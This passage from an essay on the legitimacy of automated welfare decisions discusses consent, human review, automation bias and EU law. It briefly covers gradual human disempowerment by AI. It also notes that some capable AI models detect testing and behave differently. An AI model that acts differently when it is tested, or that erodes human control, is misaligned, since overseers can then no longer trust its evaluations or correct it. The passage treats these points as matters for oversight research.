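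The last part of the test matters because people can hold a power for years without using it. In *Lavender v. Minister of Housing* (1970), an English minister refused a company permission to dig gravel on good farmland because his policy was to refuse such requests whenever the Minister of Agriculture objected. The court quashed the refusal because the Minister of Agriculture had in effect made the decision. A caseworker who always upholds the system's decisions is in much the same position, even if the rules give her the final say.

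The office could check this with its own records. If caseworkers re-read a random 500 refusals a year and 4% of the system's refusals are wrong, careful readers should reverse about 20. If they reverse none, either the system's error rate is far lower than expected or the caseworkers are not reading carefully. The director can find out which by including, without telling them, some old claims whose refusals the tribunal has already overturned. If the caseworkers uphold most of those refusals too, the system is making the decisions and nobody is controlling it.

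## What consent and participation require

If caseworkers checked the system's refusals carefully, the office would have some control over the system, but the claimants would still have had no say in whether to adopt it. Danaher developed the best-known version of this complaint in 2016 by adapting an argument about rule by experts.

### Why knowing better doesn't make someone the boss

The American philosopher David Estlund wanted to find out what is wrong with epistocracy, meaning rule by the people who know best. In Danaher's summary, the case for it runs:

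1. Some political decisions are better than others, by standards that don't depend on how anyone reached them.
2. In any society, some people are better than the rest at telling which decisions these are.
3. If so, decision-making is more likely to be legitimate when those people have all or most of the power.
4. So legitimacy is more likely when power belongs to a knowledgeable elite.

In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund accepts that some decisions are better than others and that some people know more, but he denies that knowing more gives them authority. He calls that inference the expert/boss fallacy. A doctor's knowledge gives a patient good reason to listen, but the doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Estlund holds that nobody has authority over others without a justification acceptable from every reasonable point of view. Lippert-Rasmussen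 explains in *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) that people can reasonably dispute who the experts are, so nobody can justify the experts' rule to all of them.

That dispute is easier to settle for a machine with a narrow job. Nobody can run a trial to find the wisest citizens, but the director ran one on old claims and counted the mistakes. But people who disagree about how much evidence a sick person should have to provide will also disagree about which decisions were mistakes.

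### Danaher's argument

Danaher relies on a different part of Estlund's theory, the requirement that people be able to follow the reasons behind a procedure that binds them. His own argument has three steps:

1. Legitimate decision procedures must let people take part in them and understand them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems leaves people less room to do either.
3. So that reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

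He separates this from worries about privacy, because a government could collect data openly, with everyone's permission, and still use it in ways nobody can understand.

A program that claimants could understand and influence would pass this test even though it would bear none of the consequences of its decisions, and a judge who kept her reasons secret would fail it.

Danaher illustrates the second premise with Amazon's warehouses, where software puts each new item wherever there is shelf space, so a novel may sit beside a frying pan. This wastes less space and speeds up orders. Workers know why the company stores things this way, but they can't find anything unless the software plots their route. Danaher fears that public offices could gradually become like this by adding one sensible system after another.

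He thinks that if the state is to treat citizens as moral equals, they must be able to examine and challenge the factors it uses against them. They needn't follow every calculation, but they must know more than the system's general purpose. A claimant who knows that the system looks for people who are too ill to work might also need to know, for example, that it gives little weight to letters from family doctors.

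One reply is that engineers should build systems people can understand. Danaher agrees that this is possible in principle but sees three obstacles. Firms and governments keep systems secret, machine learning produces rules that even programmers struggle to explain, and each program usually depends on many others. He also considers the reply that the real rulers are the people who write the software. He answers that if the programmers understand it, the public has exchanged rule by algorithm for rule by experts, which Estlund had already given reasons to reject.

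The demand for understanding would rule out much of ordinary government if it were an absolute condition, since few people could explain how a central bank sets interest rates or how a regulator tests a new drug. The demand is still attractive, and Danaher himself weighs procedures against outcomes, so it makes more sense to treat a loss of understanding as a drawback that a large enough gain in accuracy might outweigh.

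### Resistance and accommodation

One remedy is to resist algorithmic systems by blocking or dismantling them. Danaher cites the writer Evgeny Morozov, who urged people to sabotage them in defence of democracy. Danaher doubts this would work, because the data come from devices that people use every day and hardly notice. He also doubts it would be right, since an understaffed tax agency, for example, can use software to find evaders its inspectors would miss. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky has suggested that automation protects minorities from the hunches of biased officials, and that members of the majority may dislike it partly because they do better under human discretion. Danaher replies that programmers can build the same biases into software, but thinks careful ones could reduce them.

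The alternative, which Danaher calls accommodation, is to keep the systems and find some way for people to continue participating. He examines four proposals.

- **Human review.** A European directive of 1995 gave people a right, with exceptions, not to face important decisions made solely by automated means, and the regulation that replaced it in 2018 contains a similar right. Danaher objects that reviewers can't assess reasoning they can't interpret. Where experts can interpret it, claimants and courts will have to take the experts' word.
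- **Enhancing human minds.** Drugs or implants might improve people's memory and reasoning. Even if everybody could have them, Danaher expects that they would do more to close the gap between experts and other people than the gap between people and machines.
- **Watching the watchers.** Citizens could record their dealings with officials, and so have better evidence than their own word. But a recording of a benefits interview doesn't explain how software weighed the medical file.
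- **Personal algorithms.** Everyone could have an artificial assistant to interpret the others. Danaher points out that most people would depend on someone else to build it. He also cites teams of human and computer chess players, in which strong human players did worse if they kept overruling the computer.

The last proposal was partly speculative in 2016, but a claimant can now ask a chatbot to explain her refusal letter, and it may help her write an appeal. Unless the office has published how its system works, though, the chatbot's explanation of the real reason for the refusal can only be a guess. Danaher concludes that a combination of review and enhancement is the most promising approach, but he isn't confident that it will arrive in time.

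### Whether voters understand their government now

Chomanski (2022) proposes a weaker version of Danaher's first premise, in which a lack of understanding and informed participation is a reason to think a decision less legitimate, but other considerations can outweigh it. Legitimacy then comes in degrees, and a government that wants to use a hard-to-understand system has to justify doing so.

He shows how a government might only pretend to meet this burden. A city council that must consult residents before it changes a law could announce a meeting open to anyone, but hold it somewhere reachable only by helicopter. Publishing a system's code is similar, because reading it takes training that most people can't afford. Welfare software is mostly used to make decisions about the sick and the poor, who are especially unlikely to have that training.

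Simpler explanations help less than they seem to. An office could tell a claimant that it would have paid her if she had sent a specialist's report, but Chomanski argues that she would still need technical knowledge to judge whether the method behind that statement is reliable. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, similarly argues that both such explanations and publishing the system's workings leave people dependent on officials and AI experts.

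Many voters wouldn't study the system even if they could. Suppose a better evidence setting would be worth $10,000 to a voter, and her vote has a one in a million chance of deciding whether the office adopts it. Her expected gain from voting well is one cent, so on selfish grounds she has no reason to spend even an hour learning about it. Chomanski cites a study of cities that invited residents to use mapping software to take part in planning, and few did, probably for this reason.

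So far, Chomanski's argument counts against the director. He then asks what the machine would replace. He imagines Queen Oona, who judges criminal cases and is harsher when she is hungry or her polo team has lost. An adviser who never explains herself makes the queen's judgments more accurate. In another version, the queen develops a skill of her own that she can't put into words, and Chomanski thinks most people would welcome that skill. If so, he argues, they should also accept a queen who gets equally accurate results by deferring to the adviser whenever the two disagree.

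Real judges are often no more transparent than the adviser. In one American study of bail, judges said they considered a defendant's ties to the community, but their decisions mostly followed the prosecutor's recommendation. Chomanski therefore suspects that voters would lose little from algorithms, since they hardly understand the decisions officials make now.

His comparison between real officials and real machines is fair, but the two versions of the queen differ in more ways than he acknowledges. People who accept the queen's right to judge have not accepted the adviser's right to do so, so treating the two alike comes close to the expert/boss fallacy.

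The public can also benefit from an understandable rule that few people have studied. Most Australians never examined how Robodebt calculated debts, but lawyers, journalists and a tribunal member did, and they could explain it to everyone else because the calculation was simple division. If the scheme had used thousands of learned factors, they would have had much more trouble finding the mistake and showing that it was unlawful.

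### Whether obscurity matters when the decider is a machine

In *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025), Mikhail Volkov challenges an earlier step in Danaher's argument. He argues that opacity makes a government illegitimate only because rulers who govern opaquely go on to violate the public's rights and their own obligations. Algorithmic deciders don't seem to have such obligations in the relevant sense, so standards made for human rulers apply to them with less force. Volkov concludes that critics of machine rule need a new explanation of what is wrong with it, not that machine rule is legitimate.

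The first part of this is persuasive. If a minister hides her reasons for closing a hospital, people object because she owes them an explanation and because they can't tell whether she took a bribe. People don't call a thunderstorm illegitimate, even though it is at least as hard to understand as her decision.

But the director chose the benefits system, unlike the storm. If she owed claimants reasons when caseworkers decided, she still owes them reasons when a machine decides, just as an employer still owes wages after replacing the payroll clerk with software. The machine's opacity then delegitimises the office's conduct because it keeps her from meeting that obligation. Lazar describes explaining a decision as giving an audience the information it needs to reach a well-justified understanding of it. The director can fail to give claimants that information whether or not a machine can have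 obligations.

### Everyone affected, or everyone coerced

Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The all-subjected principle gives a say to everyone whom the decision coerces or, in some versions, legally binds.

The all-affected principle fits the idea that claimants deserve a voice because they live with the results, but it is hard to limit. The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that almost any decision might affect almost anyone, so the most defensible form of the principle would give nearly everybody in the world a vote on nearly everything. The principle can also give people a say they should not have. In Robert Nozick's example, a woman's choice among four suitors will change all their lives, yet nobody thinks the five of them should vote on whom she marries.

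The all-subjected principle avoids this problem because the woman's choice doesn't coerce her suitors. It is harder to apply at the benefits office, where the state forces taxpayers to fund the allowance but doesn't obviously force a claimant to do anything by refusing to pay her. If coercion is what counts, her claim to a voice comes less from the refusal than from the laws she lives under like everyone else. The version of the principle based on being legally bound suits her case better, since the decision settles what she may lawfully receive.

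The principles also leave open how much say each person should have. Suppose 20,000 people receive $10,000 a year each, and a million taxpayers pay $200 each to fund this. With one vote per person, the recipients have about 2% of the votes. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey propose that power be proportional to people's stakes. If money measured the stakes, the recipients would have half the votes, because each group has $200 million at stake. A sick recipient has more to lose than the money, so she might deserve more votes than this would give her.

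Engin and colleagues treat a community's ability to understand, contest and shape the systems that govern it as a separate condition of legitimacy, which individual rights to contest decisions don't satisfy even when taken together. For example, a thousand claimants can each win an appeal without any of them influencing the evidence setting.

The principles of consent and participation require that everyone who bears the results of a decision have a say in it. This doesn't imply that everyone who decides must bear the results, just as a rule that every member must have a key doesn't imply that a locksmith who keeps a copy must be a member. A rule that only affected people may decide would exclude the machine, but it would also exclude judges with no connection to the parties, whom the law prefers for that reason.

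### Signing, staying and hypothetically agreeing

A say in a collective decision is weaker than consent, because a person can vote and still be outvoted. Consent would let each claimant decide for herself. Philosophers have described several kinds of consent.

Someone gives actual consent by agreeing, in words or by a clear sign. Such consent counts for little when the only alternative is to go without the allowance, but the office could let every claimant choose between the system and a caseworker. If the system answered in two days and the caseworker in ten weeks, a claimant whose rent was due in four weeks would hardly be free to choose the caseworker. If both took two weeks, her choice would be good evidence of consent. The director would have to keep enough caseworkers to prevent long waits from taking away that choice. Even then, the claimant would have agreed only to who decides her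 claim, and the evidence setting would affect people who never agreed to it.

Locke relied on tacit consent to explain why people who never swore allegiance to a government must obey it. In section 119 of the *Second Treatise*, he says that anyone who owns land under a government, lodges there for a week, or merely travels on its roads has consented to obey its laws while there. David Hume answered in 1748 that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day can't choose to leave. He compared the peasant to a man carried aboard a ship asleep, who doesn't consent to the captain's rule just because he doesn't jump into the sea. A sick person who applies to the only office that pays the allowance has a similar lack of choice.

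Others ask what people would agree to if they were reasonable and well informed. *Democratic Obligations and Technological Threats to Legitimacy* describes two such tests. John Christman's is whether reasonable citizens would feel alienated from a principle after reflecting on it and on how they came to hold their values. Pettit's is whether people disappointed by a decision can put it down to tough luck. A claimant might see a refusal that way if the system's errors were rare and scattered, but not if it kept refusing people with the same poorly understood illness.

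This hypothetical consent can favour the director. Suppose people who don't know whether they will ever fall ill must choose between caseworkers who wrongly refuse 40 valid claims in 1,000 and a system that wrongly refuses 20. If nothing else differed, most would choose the system. But the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin pointed out that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. A surgeon can't operate on a competent patient who has refused, even after proving that a sensible patient would have agreed. The thought experiment gives the director good reasons to use the system, but she still needs permission from someone.

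Song suggests in *Legitimacy as Affirmation* that citizens who affirm their state in effect license it to use its power over them. On this view, their support can partly substitute for formal consent. But the support would have to be for what the office really does, so claimants who are content because they think a caseworker reads every file have not affirmed having a machine decide their claims.

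### The case for authority without consent

Raz's service conception justifies authority by how well it helps people act on reasons they already have, which offers the director a way to do without consent. *Democratic Obligations and Technological Threats to Legitimacy* gives the example of a wildlife guide who tells visitors watching elephants that it is time to leave. The visitors already have reason to avoid being trampled, and they are more likely to avoid it if they obey her than if they judge the elephants' mood themselves.

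This argument does not depend on whether the guide could also be trampled, or on whether she is a person. If an alarm detected danger more reliably than she does, the visitors should follow the alarm. Raz's view therefore contradicts the premise that a legitimate decider must have a stake in the outcome, for a reason that people under authority can recognise as their own.

Jason Brennan argues in *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011) that citizens have a right that anyone with political power over them be competent and use that power competently, and that universal suffrage violates this right. A claimant could invoke the same right to demand that the system decide their case instead of a careless caseworker. Brennan admits that reasonable people could object to limiting the vote to the competent, but he considers this less unjust than rule by the ignorant.

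Raz's argument applies better to the caseworkers than to a claimant who is refused. The caseworkers have a duty to pay people who qualify and refuse people who don't, so they have reason to follow the system if it does this more reliably than they would. A refused claimant isn't trying to work out what to do, so the letter doesn't guide her as the tour guide does. She has reason to accept a fair and accurate way of sharing out public money, but that reason is weaker when the office gets her own case wrong.

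She also has to be able to tell that the system is reliable. *Authority and Expertise* argues that expert authority is justified only if it remedies the subject's own shortcomings and obeying the expert doesn't leave her with very similar problems. A claimant who can't judge medical evidence may be no better at judging a firm's statistics. An independent audit would help if she had good reason to trust the auditors.

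Raz recognised that people sometimes have more reason to decide for themselves than to decide well. A mother might choose a better husband for her daughter than the daughter would, and still have no right to choose. Some philosophers think the same applies to a whole people governing itself. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues that Raz's test does not capture when a democracy's authority is legitimate.

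Fabienne Peter's theory, which *Democratic Obligations and Technological Threats to Legitimacy* largely adopts, applies Raz's view to some decisions and the democrats' view to others. When we can establish what ought to be done, a decision is legitimate if it reflects that. Otherwise, people with valid but conflicting claims need a fair way to settle them. If the theory is right, the director can defend the machine on Raz's grounds when it finds a damaged spine on a scan, but the people or their representatives have to choose the evidence setting, because it settles a conflict between people's claims.

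### Whether a majority can vote a machine into power

If the legislature debated the system in public, approved the evidence setting and authorised the director to use it, that would answer much of the complaint that nobody asked the citizens. Landa and Pevnick (2019) argue that a well-functioning representative democracy can put unusually competent people in power without provoking Estlund's objections to epistocracy. The same could be true of a competent machine. The citizens' own representatives would have chosen it and could remove it, so officials would not be telling citizens that a machine knows better than they do.

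Dissenters would still be subject to the system, as they are to every law they voted against. Majority rule binds them on the understanding that they had an equal vote and can try again to change the law. A claimant who opposed the system has no special complaint on this ground if she took part on equal terms and the majority didn't sacrifice her basic interests for its own convenience. But the majority may never need the allowance, and the 20,000 recipients in the earlier figures can't outvote a million taxpayers, whether a person or a machine applies the rule.

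A vote to let machines make the laws as well would be different, because it would decide whether the losers could try to win a later vote. Estlund (2019) asks whether democracy is required even if voters would decide against it. Mill thought that a person who sells himself into slavery gives up his freedom rather than exercising it, and that the principle of freedom can't require letting anyone do this. A majority that permanently gave up the power to govern would also give up the share belonging to everyone else, including people not yet born.

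In a 1789 letter to Madison, Thomas Jefferson worried about people bound by laws made before their time. He calculated from mortality tables that most of the adults alive at any time would be dead in about 19 years, and argued that laws should lapse by then unless the living renewed them. Few countries have followed his advice, partly because frequent lapses would make it hard to plan. But an old statute does little harm to later generations if they can repeal it. They have a much stronger complaint about a choice they can't undo.

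Newfoundland is an example of a democracy that voted to stop governing itself. It was a self-governing dominion of the British Empire, and by 1933 it was close to bankruptcy. Its legislature agreed to suspend itself, and from 1934 a governor and six commissioners appointed by London ran the country. In 1946 voters elected a convention to discuss its future government. In the first of two referendums in 1948, only about 14% voted to keep the commission, and Newfoundland joined Canada the following year. Rule by commission ended after 15 years because London was willing to end it and because Newfoundlanders still knew how to hold elections and run an administration.

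### When people can no longer reverse the vote

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose that ability without anyone seizing power. States, economies and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on human beings. A government needs workers who pay taxes and soldiers who obey orders, so it can't ignore them completely. If machines did most of the work and the policing, the government could manage without people's cooperation, and people would have less power to make it respect their votes. Citizens might also come to rely on machines to understand politics, and then find it harder to notice that the system no longer served them.

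This theory is about the future, and some present facts count against it. Retired people often keep a great deal of political influence although they no longer work. But they live among workers on whom the state still depends, so their influence may be weak evidence about a country where hardly anyone is needed. Political scientists have also long argued, though this is disputed, that governments funded by oil can listen to their citizens less because they need less tax from them, which supports the theory.

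The loss could begin in a single office. Suppose 15% of the benefits office's caseworkers leave each year after the system arrives, and the director replaces none of them. The share remaining after n years is

0.85ⁿ

which is 52% after four years and 44% after five. If the office needs at least half its old staff to take back the work, it passes that point during the fifth year. Voters who elect a legislature every five years would get their first chance to change course just after it had become impractical. The office could train new people, but the experienced caseworkers who would have taught them would be leaving too.

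A time limit on the authorisation helps only if the office keeps an alternative to the machine. The legislature could require staff to keep deciding some claims by hand, perhaps a tenth. This would cost money every year and might look wasteful while the system worked well. The expense is easier to justify for a system that decides who gets an income than for one that allocates parking spaces. It would be easier still to justify if machines were about to take over many offices at once, because those offices could no longer borrow staff from each other.

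### The same rule, voted in or imposed

Having a vote can also change how people behave under a rule. Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman tested this in *Institutions and Behavior* (2010). Students in groups of four played repeated rounds in pairs. Two players who cooperated got 50 points each, and two who didn't got 40 each. If only one cooperated, she got 10 and the other got 60, so a selfish player did better by not cooperating.

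After ten rounds, the students voted on whether to fine anyone who failed to cooperate with a cooperating partner. The fine would cut the reward for not cooperating in that case from 60 points to 48, making cooperation the better choice with a partner who cooperated. But a player who expected her partner not to cooperate would still do better by refusing too.

The computer then decided at random whether to count the votes or ignore them. If it ignored them, it chose at random whether to impose the fine. The students learned which had happened. In the next round, about 72% cooperated where a vote had imposed the fine, compared with about 50% where the computer had.

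Some of that gap arose because groups that vote for a fine contain more people who like to cooperate. The researchers knew how everyone had voted, even in the groups whose votes the computer ignored, so they could compare students who had voted the same way. Among students who had voted for the fine, about 82% cooperated when the vote decided and about 58% when the computer did. The vote therefore seems to have had an effect of its own. One possible reason is that students inferred from a successful vote that others in the group wanted to cooperate too.

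The experiment supports consulting people before adopting a rule, but it provides little evidence against government by machines. The researchers didn't compare the computer with a person who imposed the fine, and students might have resented a human dictator just as much. The computer also applied the fine in both cases, so students who had voted for it cooperated readily under a rule that a machine enforced. Finally, the researchers measured cooperation for small rewards, not the right to make decisions about people. A vote could make claimants more willing to send accurate evidence without proving that the office had a right to refuse them.

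### What people tell pollsters

Support for replacing politicians with machines has varied widely between surveys and countries. In 2019, IE University in Madrid reported that about a quarter of Europeans would let artificial intelligence make important decisions about running their country. In 2021, it asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about cutting the number of national MPs and giving their seats to an algorithm. 51% of Europeans were in favour. Support was 66% in Spain and 59% in Italy, while 69% of British respondents were opposed. Outside Europe, 75% of respondents in China approved and 60% in the United States disapproved.

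Opinion may have shifted in those two years, but the question also changed. Many people would like fewer politicians whatever replaced them. A survey also doesn't show how respondents imagined the algorithm, or whether they thought they could vote it out.

In an experiment published in 2020, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich asked 572 participants to consider decisions made by European Union politicians alone, by an algorithm alone, or by politicians and an algorithm together. Participants tended to see the algorithm alone as illegitimate. They rated the procedures and results of the mixed arrangement about as highly as those of the politicians alone, though they thought the politicians alone were more democratic.

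Later surveys also found that people worry about AI in politics but are tempted to rely on it. In IE University's 2024 survey, about two-thirds of Europeans feared that AI would be used to manipulate elections, but about a third of those aged 25 to 34 said they would trust an AI app to vote for them. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that surveys people in dozens of countries, found in 2025 that respondents trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. This may reflect how little they trust those representatives.

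Voters have been less enthusiastic when machines have stood for office. *Synthetic political actors*, a 2026 study, describes earlier research that treats AI candidates and parties as attempts to hand representation to algorithms. In Britain's general election of July 2024, the businessman Steve Endacott stood in Brighton Pavilion as "AI Steve", promising to let a chatbot gather residents' views and shape his policies. He came last, with 179 votes. An unknown independent might have done as badly without the chatbot, and Endacott himself would have taken the seat if he had won.

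## Choosing a response

People have proposed many ways to make machine decisions acceptable, but most address only one or two of the reasons for wanting a decider who shares the consequences. For example, a vote in the legislature could allow the director to use the system, but it would not help a claimant who wants somebody to read her file or explain why the office refused her.

### Which remedy answers which reason

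| Remedy | Reason it answers | What it leaves unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| A human decider drawn from people subject to the rule | The decider should be someone who could be in the claimant's place | Extra mistakes, if the machine is more accurate |
| Human review on request | Somebody should take this claimant seriously | Claimants who never ask; faults in the settings |
| Machine advice only | A person should decide and answer for it | Whether the person does more than agree |
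| A citizens' panel that sets aims and can stop the system | People who live under a rule should have a say in it | Mistakes in single cases |
| Individual choice of a machine decider | Claimants should consent to their decider | The evidence setting, which no claimant chooses |
| Compensation for wrongful refusals | The deploying body should have a reason to take care | Victims who never claim, and those who want an explanation |
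| A bond that the firm forfeits for mistakes | The firm should have something to lose | Harm that exceeds the bond |
| Using the system on the office's own officials first | Officials should know what the system is like and have reason to fix it | Claimants whose lives differ from the officials' |

None of these would make the machine itself suffer for its mistakes, which would add a victim without helping a claimant.

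Only the first remedy puts a claim before someone who could have been in the claimant's place. British tribunals that hear disability benefit appeals usually include a member who is disabled or has worked with disabled people, alongside a judge and a doctor. Using such panels for first decisions would take many people. If each panel of three decided ten claims a day, 100,000 claims would take 30,000 days of members' time. The office could more easily hire former claimants as caseworkers, though they might still make more mistakes than the machine.

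Machine advice is most useful when the caseworker can check it. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), on American food assistance, cites a randomised trial in which accurate chatbots helped caseworkers answer factual questions. A caseworker can look up whether the rules require a certain form, but a recommendation to refuse is harder to check because the system has combined everything in the file into one answer. The legal scholars Re and Solow-Niederman also warn that dividing the work between human and AI adjudicators creates difficulties. They expect AI to push courts towards standardised decisions and away from discretionary moral judgment.

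Letting each claimant choose between the machine and a caseworker would largely answer the complaint about consent, as long as both were equally quick. But welfare advisers would soon learn which of the two granted more doubtful claims, and claimants who had no adviser would choose without that knowledge.

### Citizens' panels

A panel of residents could choose the evidence setting, since neither the engineers nor the director has any special right to do so. In *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, Pop Stefanija and Heyman (2026) describe a citizen jury in Brussels where about 20 residents considered an imaginary AI system that would ration electricity during a shortage. They listed which households should come first and set conditions on how the system should work.

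Pop Stefanija and Heyman found that the jury let people without expertise be heard and helped them make sense of the subject together. But it also narrowed the problems they could raise. The organisers and researchers had agreed on the question, the scenario and the expert witnesses beforehand. Residents who have come to discuss how a machine should share out electricity will find it hard to argue that a machine shouldn't do it at all.

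The benefits office could avoid this by first asking its panel whether to use the system at all. The panel would also need some power afterwards, or the director could ignore it. For example, the panel could set a limit on wrongful refusals and suspend the system whenever a monthly sample exceeded that limit. Twenty people drawn by lot have no mandate to do this, so the legislature would have to give them one. It would also have to make sure that enough caseworkers remained to take over during a suspension.

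### Making the deploying body pay

Compensation gives the office little reason to be careful if most of the people it wrongs never claim. A bond can work without their claims. American coal companies have to post a bond before they dig, and the money pays for restoring the land if they don't. The firm could deposit money with the tribunal and lose a fixed sum for each mistake that auditors found in a random sample. The penalty would have to cover wrongful payments as well, or the firm could protect its deposit by having the system pay everyone.

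The office could also use the system on its own staff before using it on the public, perhaps to decide their claims for sick pay. Congress tried something like this in the Affordable Care Act of 2010, which made its members and their staff buy health insurance through the Act's new marketplaces. In 2013 the government ruled that it could keep paying part of their premiums, as an employer would. Officials who are subject to their own rule have an incentive to improve it for everyone, but also to soften it for themselves.

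A trial on staff would also be a poor way to find mistakes. If the office's staff make 20 claims in a year and the system gets 3% of claims wrong, the trial has about a 54% chance (0.97²⁰) of finding no mistakes. The staff also have regular payslips and probably a regular doctor, and some claimants have neither. The officials would at least learn what it is like to fill in the forms and receive the letters.

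### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

Lawmakers choose human review more often than any other safeguard. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) surveyed 41 laws and policy documents. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machine, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that all of them assume people can supervise algorithms effectively, and that most of the evidence suggests they can't.

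The best-known problem is automation bias, a tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Training reduces it but doesn't remove it. Green reports that police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several American jurisdictions made the opposite mistake, often overriding recommendations to release defendants, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations of how an algorithm reached its answer have sometimes led people to trust wrong answers more.

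Green thinks part of the difficulty is built into the task. An agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to spot its bad predictions.

Research since then has mostly supported him. In an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one built to be fair. According to the EU Policy Lab (2025), the fair system reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it. Employers who want less discrimination should improve the system first, since the professionals did not make up for its faults.

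The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, however experienced they were. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people judging answers from an AI they knew to be right most of the time, and concludes that helping such judges is far from simple.

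Benefits caseworkers may be especially prone to trust software that appears only to apply the rules. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) considers Avola, a tool that advises caseworkers on eligibility. According to a public register of algorithms, Avola decides nothing automatically because the caseworker has the final say. But caseworkers may think the tool simply "implements the law" and so fail to look for errors, which could leave eligible people without benefits. The paper examines this risk but does not count actual mistakes.

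Green's case is weaker against the kind of review that the director proposes. In most of these studies, people saw the machine's answer before forming their own, and they often had no information that the machine lacked. A claimant who asks for review can send the specialist's report that was missing from her file, which gives the caseworker better evidence than the system had. Green himself mentions an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of a risk-scoring tool's errors. They also knew what callers had reported about the families.

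Review on request still reaches only the claimants who ask for it, and Green points out that if the review is slow, the harm happens anyway. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that debates about oversight focus on the person operating the system and should also cover whether the person judged can understand, question and change the decision. Even a caseworker with excellent judgment can't help a claimant who thinks the refusal is final and so never asks for a review.

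### Reviewers who take the blame

A reviewer who can't correct a system may still take the blame for its errors. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him. According to Green, all three companies behind the system blamed the police investigation. The police chief called the investigation sloppy on national television, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers should have investigated more carefully, but Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to put such a poor system into use.

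The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls people in the detective's position "moral crumple zones". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Similarly, a human operator can absorb the blame for a failure and protect the people who designed the system or decided to use it.

Organisations can benefit from this arrangement even when nothing goes wrong. Green describes how Austria's public employment service praised the precision of an algorithm that assessed job seekers, but called it only a "second opinion" when people objected. The agency could take credit for the algorithm's accuracy and leave responsibility for its mistakes with the staff who were supposed to catch them.

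Suppose a caseworker at the benefits office upholds a refusal, and the tribunal later finds that the claimant was seriously ill. The caseworker had ten minutes for the file and had never seen the evidence setting. Reversing the refusal required a page of written reasons, while upholding it took one click. It would be unfair to discipline her for a result that the director's procedure made likely. But if she had an hour and the specialist's report, and still upheld the refusal without reading the report, she couldn't blame the machine. The director should answer for the settings and the working conditions, the firm for faults it knew about and concealed, and the caseworker for what she could reasonably have noticed and changed.

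### What makes review real

Caseworkers need enough time to read the whole file, and they should read it before they see what the system decided. Green cites studies in which people used algorithmic advice better when they had to reach a preliminary decision first. Working this way takes longer than checking the system's reasons, so an office that counts how many files its caseworkers close per hour will discourage it.

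They also need information. EDPS recommends that systems show confidence levels for their results, explain those results, and hand over cases they are not equipped to decide, such as a welfare claim in which the income records contradict each other. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that all oversight requires someone who can evaluate the system. He thinks this requirement can be met for the statistical tools that advise American judges on sentencing, because anyone with statistical training could assess them if their makers disclosed how they work. It is harder to meet for the most capable AI models, some of which can detect when someone is testing them and behave differently. The benefits system is probably closer to the sentencing tools, but the director would have to reconsider if the firm later replaced it with a much more capable one.

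The third requirement is authority. EDPS notes that reviewers may be afraid to override a system in case it turns out to have been right. Other reviewers have no power at all. After exams were cancelled in 2020 because of the pandemic, England's exams regulator used an algorithm to standardise grades. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was used.

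Authority over single cases isn't enough if the same mistake recurs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes an example in which software evaluates job applicants. Some overseers can ignore its evaluation of an applicant and make their own. Others monitor the whole system and can stop the software. The benefits office similarly needs somebody who can suspend a setting once reviewers have corrected the same mistake several times.

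Finally, the office should record reversals and whether each was right. Green reports that some official guidance treats a reviewer who agrees with the machine too often as a sign that the decision is really automated. A low reversal rate is worth investigating, but a target for reversals would be a mistake. Suppose two caseworkers review the same number of refusals and each reverses 100. The first corrects 90 mistakes and makes 10 new ones, while the second corrects 20 and makes 80. Their reversal rates are the same, but the second caseworker's reversals have increased the number of wrong decisions by 60.

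Green wants agencies to prove that review works before they rely on it. They would have to test how people use the algorithm, publish a justification for adopting it, and get approval from the public or an elected body. Under his proposal, a trustworthy algorithm could make most decisions that require little discretion, while people would normally make those that require a lot. German law divides decisions in roughly the same way.

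### The law in late 2026

Under Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a decision with legal or similarly significant effects can be based solely on automated processing only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation that provides safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. The rules are stricter for health data, which would be hard to avoid using in decisions about a sickness allowance. In an EU country the director would probably need new legislation, since her statute mentions only staff. Explicit consent means little from people who can't get the allowance elsewhere.

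Green objects that the word "solely" gives organisations a reason to add a token human. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder to avoid the rule this way in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had rejected an applicant after receiving a low score from SCHUFA, which argued that it only supplied scores and lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it. By the same reasoning, the director could not avoid Article 22 by calling the system's refusals "recommendations" if her caseworkers almost always followed them.

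In February 2025 the court ruled in a case where a phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. It held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that giving her a complex formula would not be enough.

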